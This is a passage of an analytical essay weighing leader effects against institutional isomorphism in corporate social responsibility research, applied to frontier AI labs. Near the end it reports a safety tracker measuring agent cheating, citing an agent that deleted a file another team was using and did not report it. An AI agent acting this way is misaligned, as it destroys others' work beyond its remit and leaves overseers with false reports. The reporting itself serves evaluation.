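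The pattern changes when strengths and concerns are analysed separately. The chief executive accounts for 26.5 percent of the variance in strengths and 21.2 percent of the variance in concerns. For year and industry, the shares are 3.9 percent and 22.8 percent. Leaders apparently influence the good programmes a company adds somewhat more than the harm it causes. Worries about AI labs are mostly about harm, so the 21.2 percent figure may be more relevant to them.

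Across KLD's six categories, which range from community projects to human rights, the chief executive's share stayed between 26.4 and 28.3 percent, while the share for inherited conditions ranged from 6.1 to 33.1 percent. Wernicke and colleagues take the stability of the chief executive's share as a sign that the effect is robust. It is also slightly odd, because a chief executive presumably has more say over donations to local schools than over conditions at a distant supplier. The method may partly explain why the share varies so little.

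### Other methods on the same ratings

Wernicke and colleagues also applied more familiar methods to the KLD ratings. The samples differ somewhat because each method needs different companies. The two "mover" methods require people who led more than one company. The strict version counts as a leader's effect only what the leader repeats at a second company, and the extended version also compares these leaders with the other chief executives of the same companies.

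| Method | Company (%) | Chief executive (%) | Sum of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-in-context | 33.8 | 29.8 | 63.6 |
| Multilevel model | 37.7 | 22.3 | 60.0 |
| Sequential decomposition | 46.0 | 12.7 | 58.7 |
| Extended mover method | 33.0 | 15.3 | 48.3 |
| Strict mover method | 33.7 | 6.8 | 40.5 |

In the first three methods, companies and their leaders together account for about 60 percent of the variance, but the split between them differs. Sequential decomposition understates the leaders' share, as it did with profit, because part of their effect is included in the company's average. With about 2.4 chief executives per company, the same correction raises the leaders' share from 12.7 percent to about 21.5 percent, close to the multilevel model's 22.3 percent.

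The CEO-in-context method probably overstates the chief executive's influence. Three inherited conditions cannot capture everything lasting about a company, and the method credits whatever they miss to the current leader. It also counts some of the predecessor's influence as the company's, because the predecessor helped shape those conditions, but the 29.8 percent left for the current leader still includes lasting company effects. About a fifth seems a safer estimate than 30 percent.

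Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019), in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attributed 59 percent of the variation in CSR scores to chief executives and 23 percent to companies. The strict mover method gives chief executives only 6.8 percent, but it rests on just 48 people because few chief executives ever run a second listed company. Estimates for much the same conduct therefore range from about 7 to 59 percent, depending heavily on how researchers separate a leader's influence from the company's lasting character.

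Quigley and Graffin's corresponding estimates for profit were 13.0 percent with sequential decomposition and 21.8 percent with a multilevel model. Leaders therefore account for about the same share of the differences in conduct as in profit. With the sequential method, the unexplained share is about 54 percent for profit but 28.6 percent for CSR, mostly because lasting differences between companies explain more of the variation in CSR.

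### When boards change the leader and the policy together

A board that wants to repair a company's reputation may appoint a new chief executive, open a sustainability department and set new targets within a few months. In a variance decomposition, all of these changes would count as the chief executive's effect. To check whether this inflated their estimate, Wernicke and colleagues repeated their analysis on 359 exogenous successions, caused by death, illness or ordinary retirement. The chief executive's share of the variance was 26.9 percent, not far below the 29.8 percent in the full sample.

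Departures caused by death, illness or retirement are weaker evidence of a chief executive's influence than they seem, because the board still chooses the successor and can pick someone to suit a policy it already has in mind. Boards also anticipate retirements years ahead.

Companies also change gradually regardless of who leads them, which makes a leader's influence difficult to isolate. Suppose that one company's CSR score rises by a point a year for twelve years because its customers increasingly expect it, while another's falls by a point a year. Each company has three chief executives who serve four years and have no influence on the score. Each successor's average would be 3 points above the predecessor's last two years at the first company and 3 points below at the second. Comparing these leaders with their predecessors, or with the company's average, would make them look very different.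 Limiting the sample to exogenous successions, such as those caused by a death, would not help, since the drift would continue under the next leader. To rule out drift, researchers need to know how much conduct changes at companies where the leader stays.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) made this kind of comparison for financial policy in *Managers with and without Style*. If chief executives have their own styles, a company's policies should change unusually sharply, in either direction, after an exogenous succession. The study found no abnormally large changes. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), their summary of an earlier draft, describes the same result for growth in assets, investment, debt and profitability in a panel of 8,615 companies. Wernicke and colleagues took their successions up to 2006 from Fee's list, so the two teams reached quite different conclusions from partly the same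 events.

Policies did change more than usual after other departures, such as dismissals, and the changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues infer that leaders do have styles, but that boards choose a leader whose style suits the change they want. On this reading, the board decides on the change and the chief executive carries it out.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Managing with Style*. They followed slightly more than 500 senior managers who moved from one large American company to another and spent at least three years at each, long enough to affect its policies. They accounted for each company's own fixed level of outcomes such as debt or acquisitions, then tested whether knowing which manager was present improved the prediction. Including the manager raised adjusted R-squared by more than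 four percentage points on average. Managers mattered most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cost-cutting. Those who bought many companies also tended to spend less on research and equipment. Managers from earlier generations were more cautious, and those with a business degree were more aggressive.

Bertrand and Schoar recognised that boards might have hired managers for their styles. They pointed out that a company whose best strategy never changed would keep hiring the same sort of manager, so no manager effect would appear. The effect they found could therefore mean that managers impose their preferences, or that companies' needs change and boards hire accordingly. They thought individual managers were central to the change in either case.

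Their result has not held up well. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023, *Revisiting managerial "style"*) tried to replicate it and found generally weaker effects. When they randomly shuffled the managers' periods in office, so that the data no longer named the manager who had made the decisions, the results were generally about as strong as with the real managers. Fee and colleagues had already reported that managers do not seem to carry their styles from one employer to the next, and that the standard statistical test is unsuitable for detecting styles. An analysis that finds style in shuffled data is presumably detecting slow changes in the companies, as in the example of the two drifting scores.

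*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023), a newer study, partly supports the view that chief executives matter. It covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, and separates the 152 sudden deaths from those that followed an illness. Share prices fell by at least 13 percent after a tenth of the sudden deaths and rose by at least 11 percent after another tenth. Average profitability hardly changed over the next two years, but only because gains at some companies offset losses at others. Changes in return on assets were 1.3 percentage points more spread out than at similar companies without a death, which is a large difference because the companies that lost their leader had typically earned about 6 percent beforehand. Investors' first reactions also predicted which companies would do better.

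Jenter and colleagues suggest that Fee and colleagues missed this because they had only 109 deaths and mixed sudden ones with slow ones, even though a long illness can disrupt a company or give it time to prepare. But the new evidence on company policies is weaker. Dividends, cash holdings and sales growth varied unusually after sudden deaths, while investment, research spending and debt did not clearly do so. A change of leader thus had a clearer effect on the company's performance than on its policies. Competence would explain that more easily than the values and experience on which upper echelons theory relies.

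Chief executives may have more influence over corporate social responsibility (CSR) than over financial policy, since lenders and shareholders watch a company's debts more closely than its volunteering scheme. *Is ESG a Managerial Style?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing their effect on CSR with a proper comparison. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance matters, which overlap heavily with CSR.) The study examined companies that lost a chief executive with experience in a charity or other non-profit organisation through sudden death, illness or personal reasons, and appointed a successor without such experience. Their CSR scores fell relative to companies where neither the old nor the new leader had such experience. If boards had simply picked leaders to fit a planned retreat from CSR, the fall should have been smaller where they had few candidates to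 choose from, but it was larger.

Cai and colleagues also found considerable selection in who gets appointed. Companies with a CSR committee were more likely to appoint a chief executive with non-profit experience, as were companies whose previous chief executive had it. Among the 1,500 large American companies they studied, the share with such a leader rose from about 8 percent in 2000 to nearly 35 percent in 2019. Institutional isomorphism could explain this rise well. If investors and the public expect companies to be more responsible, boards may respond by hiring similar people. These leaders would still have real influence, but outside pressure would be reaching the company through them.

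### What else comes and goes with the chief executive

The CEO-in-context method, like the older ones, attributes to the chief executive whatever a finance director or head of research changes during the same years. This matters in accounting, at least. *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes* (Kutter, 2022) reports that including the finance director's identity in a model of misreported accounts raised adjusted R-squared by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for the chief executive's identity.

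Employees' beliefs matter too. In *Red, blue, and purple firms* (2017), Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick used employees' political donations to estimate the prevailing beliefs inside large American companies and found that these beliefs predicted advances in CSR. The link appeared stronger in companies that depend heavily on skilled people, as frontier labs do. It was also stronger where the chief executive had spent a long time in the organisation. A leader who rose through a company probably shares many of its beliefs, in which case even a perfect record of its conduct could not show whether the leader's beliefs or the employees' shaped it.

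Ratings may also be unreliable because a company can improve its score by publishing policies that change little in practice. Kutter avoided this problem by studying 28,590 violations that more than 50 American federal agencies penalised between 2000 and 2018. Who led a company was associated with how often and how severely it broke the rules, and the association was stronger for workplace safety, employment and environmental offences than for financial ones. Chief executives with many safety violations also tended to have many environmental ones. Chief executives accounted for at least 56 percent of the variation that the model explained, not of all variation.

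More of these offences occurred under more capable chief executives, as judged by the revenue they generated or by investors' opinion of them. So replacing a leader with a more capable one would not necessarily make a company safer.

Employees' experience of a company seems to respond less to a change of chief executive. Li, Chen and Shen (2024), in *Steering the intangible wheel*, used employee reviews to measure how corporate culture changed at about 1,500 large American companies. They found that chief executives had only a modest effect, larger than the industry's but smaller than the company's. The effect was weaker where the predecessor kept some influence. A new leader can presumably cancel a programme much faster than they can change the habits of several thousand people. This matters for AI safety wherever it depends on engineers reporting problems that nobody has asked about.

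### Where leaders have more room

Wernicke and colleagues tested whether the CEO effect grows with managerial discretion by comparing industries in the top and bottom 40 percent of a published ranking of discretion. Chief executives accounted for 32.7 percent of the variance in CSR in the high-discretion industries and 27.0 percent in the low-discretion ones. When the researchers instead grouped chief executives by how much spare money their companies had when they took over, the figures were 32.9 percent for those with more and 27.0 percent for those with less.

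Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but neither is large, and they are reported without margins of error. The share was still 27 percent where leaders supposedly had little freedom, which is perhaps more telling. One reason may be that the ranking describes strategy in general, while CSR is voluntary everywhere. Another may be that leaders did not cause all of the 27 percent.

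Chief executives have unusual influence over acquisitions because buying another company is a single large decision that they usually have to want. In *Disentangling the microfoundations of acquisition behavior and performance*, Meyer-Doyle, Lee and Helfat (2019) used a multilevel model suited to counts to split the variance in the number, size, type and quality of companies' yearly acquisitions. Both the company and the chief executive explained some of the variance, but the CEO effect was "notably larger". For CSR, the company explained more than the chief executive in every method that Wernicke and colleagues tried. This difference would make sense if leaders have most influence over rare, discrete decisions and least over what many people do every day. The chief executive of an AI lab would then have more influence over signing a military contract or releasing a model than over careful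 testing, which depends more on the lab's culture.

Outside pressure can limit a chief executive's influence on social responsibility. *CEO influence on strategic decisions and firm outcomes* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, links a trait it calls CEO femininity to higher levels of corporate social responsibility in 100 of the largest American companies. The link was weaker where institutional investors, such as pension funds, owned more of the shares or where the company was at greater risk.

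A complex environment may widen the differences between leaders. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos present a theoretical model of managers who have limited attention and choose where to direct it. In complex environments, these managers focus on what they already know best, so small differences in expertise lead to large differences in what their companies do. In simpler environments, they can spread their attention and compensate for their weaknesses. This gives upper echelons theory a more precise reason to expect companies to diverge under uncertainty. However, the managers in the model do not observe one another, so it leaves out the copying that is central to institutional isomorphism.

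### From the leader to the leader's beliefs

Upper echelons theory also needs evidence that leaders' values cause these differences. Chin, Hambrick and Treviño looked for it in *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013), using the political donations that chief executives had made in the years before they took the job. The company's later conduct could not have influenced those donations.

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño found that companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances in corporate social responsibility (CSR) than those with conservative ones. Conservative chief executives were "fair weather supporters" who cut CSR when results were poor, while liberal ones appeared to support it more or less unconditionally (quoted in Social Science Space, 2013). The researchers interpreted this as values prevailing over circumstances.

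If conservative chief executives fund corporate social responsibility in good years and cut it in bad ones, while liberal ones keep paying, the gap between them should be widest when money is short. But Wernicke and colleagues found that chief executives had a larger effect at companies with plenty to spare. The two results may be compatible, since having spare cash at the start of a chief executive's tenure is not the same as having had good results last year. Still, they suggest looking for the influence of a leader's convictions at different times, and that difference matters in practice for a lab under financial strain.

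Later research has not settled whether ideology matters as much as it first seemed to. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), which covers 751 American chief executives, again found that companies with liberal chief executives acted more responsibly and less irresponsibly. But Petrenko and colleagues in 2016, and Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick in 2017, found that a chief executive's ideology did not predict CSR. The 2017 result is notable because Hambrick co-wrote both the 2013 article and the original statement of upper echelons theory.

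A reliable link between a belief and conduct can also be small. Cai and colleagues studied non-profit experience, which is part of a career and not a belief, but their results allow a rough calculation. Within the same company, CSR scores were about 21 percent of a standard deviation higher under a leader with such experience. If 35 percent of leaders have it, the variance it creates is 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.21², or about 1 percent of the total. Chief executives as a whole account for something like 20 percent, so the typical difference between leaders would be the square root of 0.20, or about 45 percent of a standard deviation. That is more than twice the difference that non-profit experience makes. Most of the variation between leaders would have to come from traits this measure misses, or from events during their tenure that had little to do with them.

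## How practices spread until organisations look alike

Researchers who study institutional isomorphism usually track a single practice through an organisational field, recording who adopts it, when, and sometimes in what form. They do this because a variance decomposition cannot detect a change that all companies make together.

### Early and late adopters

In the late nineteenth century, many American city governments gave jobs to supporters of the party in power. Reformers wanted civil service procedures instead, under which candidates sit an examination and politicians cannot dismiss employees for their party membership. In a 1983 article, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how these procedures spread between 1880 and 1935. They tested whether a city's characteristics, such as its size and share of immigrants, predicted when it would adopt them.

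Until about 1915, the cities that adopted civil service reform were those whose circumstances gave them a reason to want it. After that, the same characteristics no longer predicted which of the remaining cities would follow. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that civil service had by then become part of what people expected of a proper city government, so cities adopted it whether or not they had the problems it was supposed to solve.

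A few states, including New York and Massachusetts, required their cities to adopt the procedures, and the reform spread much faster there than in states that left the decision to the cities. This kind of coercive pressure is easy to recognise because it comes from a law with a known date. The claim about expectations in the other states is based on city characteristics becoming weaker predictors of adoption, but they would have weakened somewhat anyway.

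Suppose that 200 of 400 cities have had a scandal over political appointments. Half of the cities with a scandal, and half of those without, have local reformers whom the researcher cannot observe. A city with neither a scandal nor reformers has a 20 percent chance of adopting civil service in any decade. A scandal doubles the chance, and so do reformers. These chances stay the same from decade to decade, so growing legitimacy plays no part.

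| Decade | Cities with a scandal that adopt (%) | Cities without one that adopt (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Second | 50 | 29 | 1.75 |
| Third | 44 | 27 | 1.6 |

*Percentages are of the cities that had not yet adopted at the start of the decade.*

In the example, a scandal seems to matter less each decade, even though its effect on any given city is constant. Cities with both a scandal and reformers adopt the reform early, so a growing share of the remaining cities with scandals have no reformers. The weakening of a predictor is therefore poor evidence that a reform has gained legitimacy. Tolbert and Zucker's result is better evidence because the traits stopped predicting adoption at all. Another test is whether cities with little need of the reform adopt it at a rising rate, as they should if its legitimacy is growing. In the example, their rate falls slightly.

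*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study when they adopted total quality management and what form it took. In this programme, staff measure their own work and keep looking for ways to remove faults. Early adopters tailored the programme to their own hospital to become more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

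The late adopters' use of the standard programme is harder to explain without institutional pressure. A hospital that adopted late for practical reasons would have had as much reason as an early one to fit the programme to its own wards. Westphal and colleagues report that the late adopters gained legitimacy, whereas one would expect them to have become more efficient if they had chosen the standard version because experience had shown it worked best. The same comparison is possible for AI labs' frontier safety frameworks, if the early ones fit a particular lab and the later ones follow a common outline.

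### Rivals and presidents in the same data

*The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (Fligstein, 1985, reprinted 2000) analysed a company's leaders and its rivals together, whereas the previous two studies were not mainly about leaders. A large company traditionally had one production department and one sales department for all its products. In the multidivisional form, separate divisions are each responsible for their own profits, and a headquarters monitors and guides them.

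Fligstein found that three circumstances best explained when large American firms adopted this structure. The first was a strategy of making several products, related or not, as the business historian Alfred Chandler had argued in 1962. The second was a president with a background in sales or finance. The third was that other firms in the industry were changing their structures.

Upper echelons theory predicts the result for presidents, and mimetic pressure would produce the result for rivals. But both results have other possible explanations. A board that already planned to expand into new businesses might have chosen a president from finance to suit that plan. Rivals may have reorganised in the same years because their markets were growing in the same way. Fligstein draws the moderate conclusion that certain people could change their companies when circumstances allowed, and that they had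 different ideas of what was rational.

The overall pace of adoption does not show which of these explanations is right. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* found that a simple model of how new technologies spread also described the spread of the multidivisional form well. In the usual model, the number of new adopters each year is proportional to the share of firms that have adopted multiplied by the share that have not. For example, if 10 percent of firms have adopted and another 4.5 percent follow within a year, the yearly figure will be 12.5 percent when half have adopted and 4.5 percent again when 90 percent have. Firms would produce this S-shaped curve whether they were copying one another for legitimacy or learning from one another that the structure was profitable. There is some evidence that it was profitable, as petroleum firms with the structure earned higher profits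 during the years when it was spreading.

Palmer, Jennings and Zhou's *Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations* (1993) looked only at the 1960s, when the structure was already common. It compared institutional, political and economic explanations and found that institutional processes, including coercive and normative ones, did much to spread the structure. This fits the idea that late adopters respond to legitimacy. It also means that if researchers measure imitation by counting the other adopters in an industry, they may partly be picking up pressure from investors or the influence of shared training.

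### When a field should converge

These studies each explain one practice after the fact. A theory that applies to any field should predict where organisations will become most alike. DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 article offers a dozen such hypotheses, some about single organisations and some about whole fields. The table lists five of the conditions in these hypotheses, with examples of what a researcher could measure.

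| Condition | Prediction | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| The field depends on one source of vital resources, or on several similar ones | Organisations are more alike | Share of funding or supplies that comes from the largest provider |
| Nobody is sure which technology or method works | Organisations model themselves on those that seem successful, and change faster | Disagreement among experts about what works |
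| Goals are ambiguous | The same as for uncertain technology | Number of conflicting aims in official statements |
| Managers and staff share professional training | Organisations are more alike | Share of managers with the same degrees or in the same associations |
| Few alternative models are visible | Organisations converge faster | Number of distinct forms that a newcomer could copy |

DiMaggio and Powell expected a dependent organisation to grow more similar to whoever supplies its resources, but not necessarily to its peers, a distinction the table leaves out. So a researcher has to know both how dependent organisations are and whether they depend on the same provider.

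The hypothesis about uncertainty is the one on which the two theories conflict, but it is hard to test properly. Researchers have to measure uncertainty separately from imitation. Otherwise, they may see organisations copying one another and infer from this that the organisations were uncertain.

### The size of the pressures

Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, combined 234 results from 51 studies. Of these, 184 were correlations between one of the three pressures and isomorphism, usually measured by whether an organisation had adopted some policy or structure. A correlation of 0 would mean that organisations under more pressure were no more likely to conform, and 1 would mean that pressure predicted conformity perfectly.

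| Pressure | Number of results | Average correlation | Range expected to hold 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |

All three averages were statistically distinguishable from zero, but Heugens and Lander described support for mimetic pressure as strong and support for the other two as mixed. They did so because the true correlation seems to vary between settings, and its range (last column) stayed above zero only for mimetic pressure. In some settings, more coercive or normative pressure apparently went with less conformity.

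The narrow range for mimetic pressure mostly reflects one type, in which organisations adopt a policy because many others have. Studies of this type supplied about 97 percent of the observations, and large samples count for more in this kind of average. The evidence was weaker for copying organisations that are large or successful, and weaker still for copying practices that seem to have worked well elsewhere. Both ranges included zero, as did those for coercive and normative pressure.

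Coercive pressure had a correlation of 0.16 with the adoption of policies and strategies but only 0.02 with the adoption of formal structures, a difference that can't be seen in the averages. Dependence on others for resources had a correlation of 0.21 with policies and almost none with structures. The policy figures are probably more relevant to whether funders can influence what an organisation does, as opposed to how it arranges its departments.

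Even so, these correlations are small. If half of all organisations had adopted a practice and half were under strong mimetic pressure, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that 54.5 percent of those under strong pressure had adopted it, compared with 45.5 percent of the rest. Each of the three pressures accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in adoption.

This figure covers one measured pressure, so it should be compared with one measured trait of the chief executive, not with the chief executive's whole share of the variance in social responsibility, which is roughly a fifth. Non-profit experience, one such trait, also accounted for only about 1 percent, so neither theory is ahead on this comparison.

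Two years later, Heugens and Lander seemed to reach a gloomier conclusion. *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009) asked whether organisations' behaviour comes from social structure or from their own choices, and described the influence of social structure as "weak". This change in question could explain the gloomier conclusion without much change in the evidence. The 2007 working paper had mainly asked whether each pressure had a reliably positive effect, and an effect can be reliable but small. Its correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 would already have justified the word "weak".

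They also changed their minds about the benefits of conformity. According to the working paper's abstract, conformity brings symbolic benefits, such as a better reputation, but not substantive ones, such as higher efficiency. The 2009 article finds that it brings both. Here too, the earlier results could have supported the later conclusion, since the average correlation in 2007 was 0.24 for substantive benefits and 0.18 for symbolic ones. However, the substantive benefits varied so much between studies that conforming probably did harm in some settings.

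Other patterns in the 2007 data are reasons for caution about the averages. Studies that compared organisations at one point in time found correlations about 0.11 higher than studies that followed them over several years, a gap larger than any of the three averages. Heugens and Lander suggest that organisations may converge in bursts and then drift apart. Less favourably for the theory, the higher correlations may reflect shared circumstances rather than pressure. Correlations were also higher in newer studies, which Heugens and Lander think may reflect a growing reluctance to publish results that contradict an established theory. They found weaker relationships for private organisations than for public ones, and in the United States than elsewhere.

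Someone who believes in strong isomorphism can still fairly reply that a correlation, like a variance decomposition, cannot detect pressure that affects every organisation in a field equally. The averages are therefore compatible with powerful common pressures, although they provide no evidence of them. To find such pressures, a researcher has to compare different fields, or the same field before and after the pressure arrived.

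### Copying or responding to the same events

In 1999 the sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined how other researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's article. They objected that researchers had concentrated on mimetic pressure and had rarely ruled out coercion or professional norms, even where either could have produced the same result. Heugens and Lander's collection suggests that the imbalance persisted, since 89 of its 184 results on pressures (48 percent) concerned imitation. The strength of imitation explains little of this imbalance, because the average correlations for the three pressures were nearly the same.

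The objection matters because the different pressures call for different responses. Suppose several hospitals in a city adopt the same quality programme within a year. They may have copied the most admired hospital, a large insurer may have started requiring the programme, or their new managers may have learned about it on the same course. Changing the insurer's contract terms would change what the hospitals do if the insurer was responsible, but might have no effect if they were copying the admired hospital.

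Researchers have answered part of the criticism by studying coercion and norms directly. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of research, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) cite studies finding that coercive pressure helped spread stock-option pay among German companies and that normative pressure influenced large American firms' adoption of new accounting standards. They also note that little research has examined how the three pressures interact, so the criticism still partly applies.

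The hospitals might also have faced rising costs and independently found the same remedy, without any institutional pressure. This possibility is a particular problem for studies that use the number of earlier adopters to predict new ones, because anything that makes a practice attractive to everyone will increase both. Such studies dominate Heugens and Lander's average for mimetic pressure.

One way to distinguish imitation from a shared response to market conditions is to trace who copied whom. If a company adopts a practice from firms where its own directors sit on the board, but not from unlinked firms in the same market, market conditions can't easily explain the pattern. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that in 1993 Pamela Haunschild found imitation spreading through such links. Shared preferences could also explain the pattern, since directors may choose to join boards whose members think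 as they do.

Another solution is to watch an organisation while it decides what to copy. Mary Still and David Strang did this in 2009 by following an elite bank's benchmarking efforts, in which employees looked for practices to adopt from other firms. The bank tended to choose very prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. This is unusually direct evidence of copying. Executives can also play a part in the process by bringing practices they learned at a previous employer. Upper echelons theorists would see this as the influence of a manager's experience, while institutional theorists would see the same event as hiring making the organisations in a field more alike.

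### Adoption on paper

Most of these studies record whether an organisation has adopted a practice, but organisations do not always follow the practices they adopt. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations under pressure often adopt a policy formally without changing their daily practice, which is known as decoupling. They do so when the expected policy would make their work less efficient, or when different groups expect incompatible things. A school might publish a detailed teaching plan to satisfy its district while teachers go on as before.

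As Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain, decoupling works only while outsiders trust the organisation to do what it has announced. The theory therefore predicts that organisations that decouple will try to avoid inspection, or at least to control who inspects them and how. Outsiders who cannot observe daily practice can look for this behaviour instead.

In *Decoupling policy from practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied share buybacks, where practice was easy to check. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and leaves managers less to spend on their own projects. Investors favoured buybacks, and many large American companies announced them, but some then bought few shares or none. Westphal and Zajac examined which companies did this.

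Announcing a buyback permits a company to buy its shares but does not oblige it to, so a company that fails to do so may have honestly changed its plans, for example because its share price rose or its cash ran out. Such changes should occur regardless of who holds power in the company. But Westphal and Zajac found that decoupling, or announcing a buyback without carrying it out, was more likely where the chief executive had more power over the board and where the company had links to others that had already done it. Companies apparently learned from their peers how to avoid carrying out a practice as well as how to adopt it.

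Both theories help explain this finding. Outside pressure made companies' announcements alike, while powerful chief executives kept their conduct different. A researcher would therefore conclude that leaders mattered a good deal from counting purchases, but hardly at all from counting announcements. However, the finding concerns the chief executive's power and offers little evidence about the values or experience on which upper echelons theory relies.

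Decoupling need not last. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe Lauren Edelman's 1992 study of equal employment law, in which American organisations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. The organisations changed their formal structures first and their practices later. One possible reason is that a company that creates an equal opportunities office for appearances also hires people whose job is to take equal opportunities seriously, and who may object if nobody else does.

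### Fields that grow less alike

Even a practice that organisations actually carry out can spread without making a field more uniform. If adopters score 1 and other organisations score 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share that has adopted. As adoption rises from 10 to 50 percent, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the organisations become less alike. At 90 percent the variance is back to 0.09, so although nearly all the organisations now use the practice, they are no more alike in this respect than they were at 10 percent.

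Studies of adoption do not test DiMaggio and Powell's central claim, that organisations within a field become more alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most researchers assume this and few test it. The results of those who did test it depend on what they measured. American school systems were more alike at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels, which are closer to the teaching. National education systems have grown more alike across the world. But in a maturing field of American higher education, the programmes colleges offered became less alike.

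Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge showed in 2009 that whether the same organisations appear to have grown alike can depend on the measure used. British public bodies had largely complied with institutional pressure, but had converged much less on a common practice. Suppose two councils contract out 10 and 30 percent of their services to private companies. If the government presses for more contracting and each adds 20 percentage points, both have complied fully, but the gap between them stays at 20 points.

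American firms in the same industry grew less alike after 1980, which is the hardest evidence to reconcile with institutional isomorphism. In *Isomorphism in reverse* (2004), Donald Hambrick, Sydney Finkelstein and two colleagues used institutional theory to explain this change. If coercive, mimetic and normative pressures make firms similar, firms should become more varied when those pressures weaken. Managers should also gain discretion, because fewer choices are off limits.

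Two leading advocates of the view that executives matter make this argument, and it fits that view. If weaker pressures to conform gave managers more discretion, that may help explain why the CEO effect on profit rose over the same decades, as Quigley and Hambrick later found. On this account, leaders' influence depends on the institutions around them, so evidence from one period may not apply to another.

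The theory now risks fitting any outcome, since researchers could attribute convergence to strong pressures and divergence to weakened ones. Firms might also have grown apart for unrelated reasons, such as new technology that made more kinds of business profitable, or competition that rewarded firms for finding a niche. To rule these out, researchers would need to measure the pressures separately from their supposed effects. Deregulation offers one opportunity, because it removes a coercive pressure from some industries but not others, on a known date. If Hambrick and his colleagues are right, differences among firms in the deregulated industries should start to grow soon afterwards, and should grow more than in other industries.

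## Why the chief executive effect cannot yet be measured at AI labs

Every estimate of the CEO effect depends on companies that have changed CEOs. Most frontier labs have had only one CEO, usually a founder, so the standard method does not work on them.

Suppose a researcher scores each lab's conduct every year, and Anthropic comes out 10 points above the average. In a regression with dummy variables for companies and chief executives, the variables for Anthropic and Dario Amodei would be identical, equal to 1 in all of Anthropic's years and 0 everywhere else, because Amodei has led the company from the start. The researcher could attribute all 10 points to the company, all 10 to Amodei, or 25 to the company and minus 15 to Amodei, and the regression would fit the data equally well. Another decade of data under Amodei would not separate the two effects, because the variables would still be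 identical.

Quigley and Graffin dropped companies with a single chief executive because the executive's effect on performance cannot be separated from the company's in those cases. A multilevel model does not solve this problem, because it separates the two effects using estimates from companies that changed leaders. If no company in the sample did, the separation depends on the model's assumptions.

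### Who has led the labs

| Company | Leader | Took over |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (co-founder) | 2019 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (co-founder) | 2021 |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | 2015 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (co-founder) | 2010, as head of DeepMind; 2023 in its present form |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (co-founder) | 2004 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk (founder) | 2023 |

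Measuring a chief executive's effect from a succession requires two leaders who each ran the company for at least a year or two while it was training frontier models. No AI lab has had such a succession. Sundar Pichai succeeded Larry Page at Google in 2015, before models of this kind existed, and Page stayed above him as head of the parent company until 2019. OpenAI replaced its chief executive in 2023 but reinstated him five days later.

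Altman's appointment in 2019 comes closest to an exception, but OpenAI's structure changed in the same year. It created a profit-making arm, with a cap on investors' returns, to pay for its research, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Nobody can tell how much of OpenAI's later behaviour came from the new chief executive rather than the new structure.

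It isn't always obvious who the leader is, either. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but answers to Pichai, so either could be responsible for a decision to delay a Gemini model. At OpenAI, president and co-founder Greg Brockman took over the ChatGPT business in July 2026 after Fidji Simo left, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). A month later, Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) quoted a report in The Verge that Altman was still chief executive but Brockman ran day-to-day operations. A dummy variable for Altman would have the same value before and after this change.

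### Splitting the variance in cheating

Labs release several models a year, so tests of those models might seem to make up for the lack of successions. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

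The five models below are an illustrative choice, not a sample.

| Model | Lab | Runs with cheating (%) | Average for the lab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 | 35.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 | 50.9 |

The overall average is 25.3 percent, and the squared distances from it add up to 3,411. If the analyst predicts each score from its lab's average, three predictions are perfect because those labs have only one model each. The predictions for the two Google models are each off by 27.4 points, which leaves 1,502 of the 3,411 unexplained. The lab therefore "explains" 56 percent of the variance.

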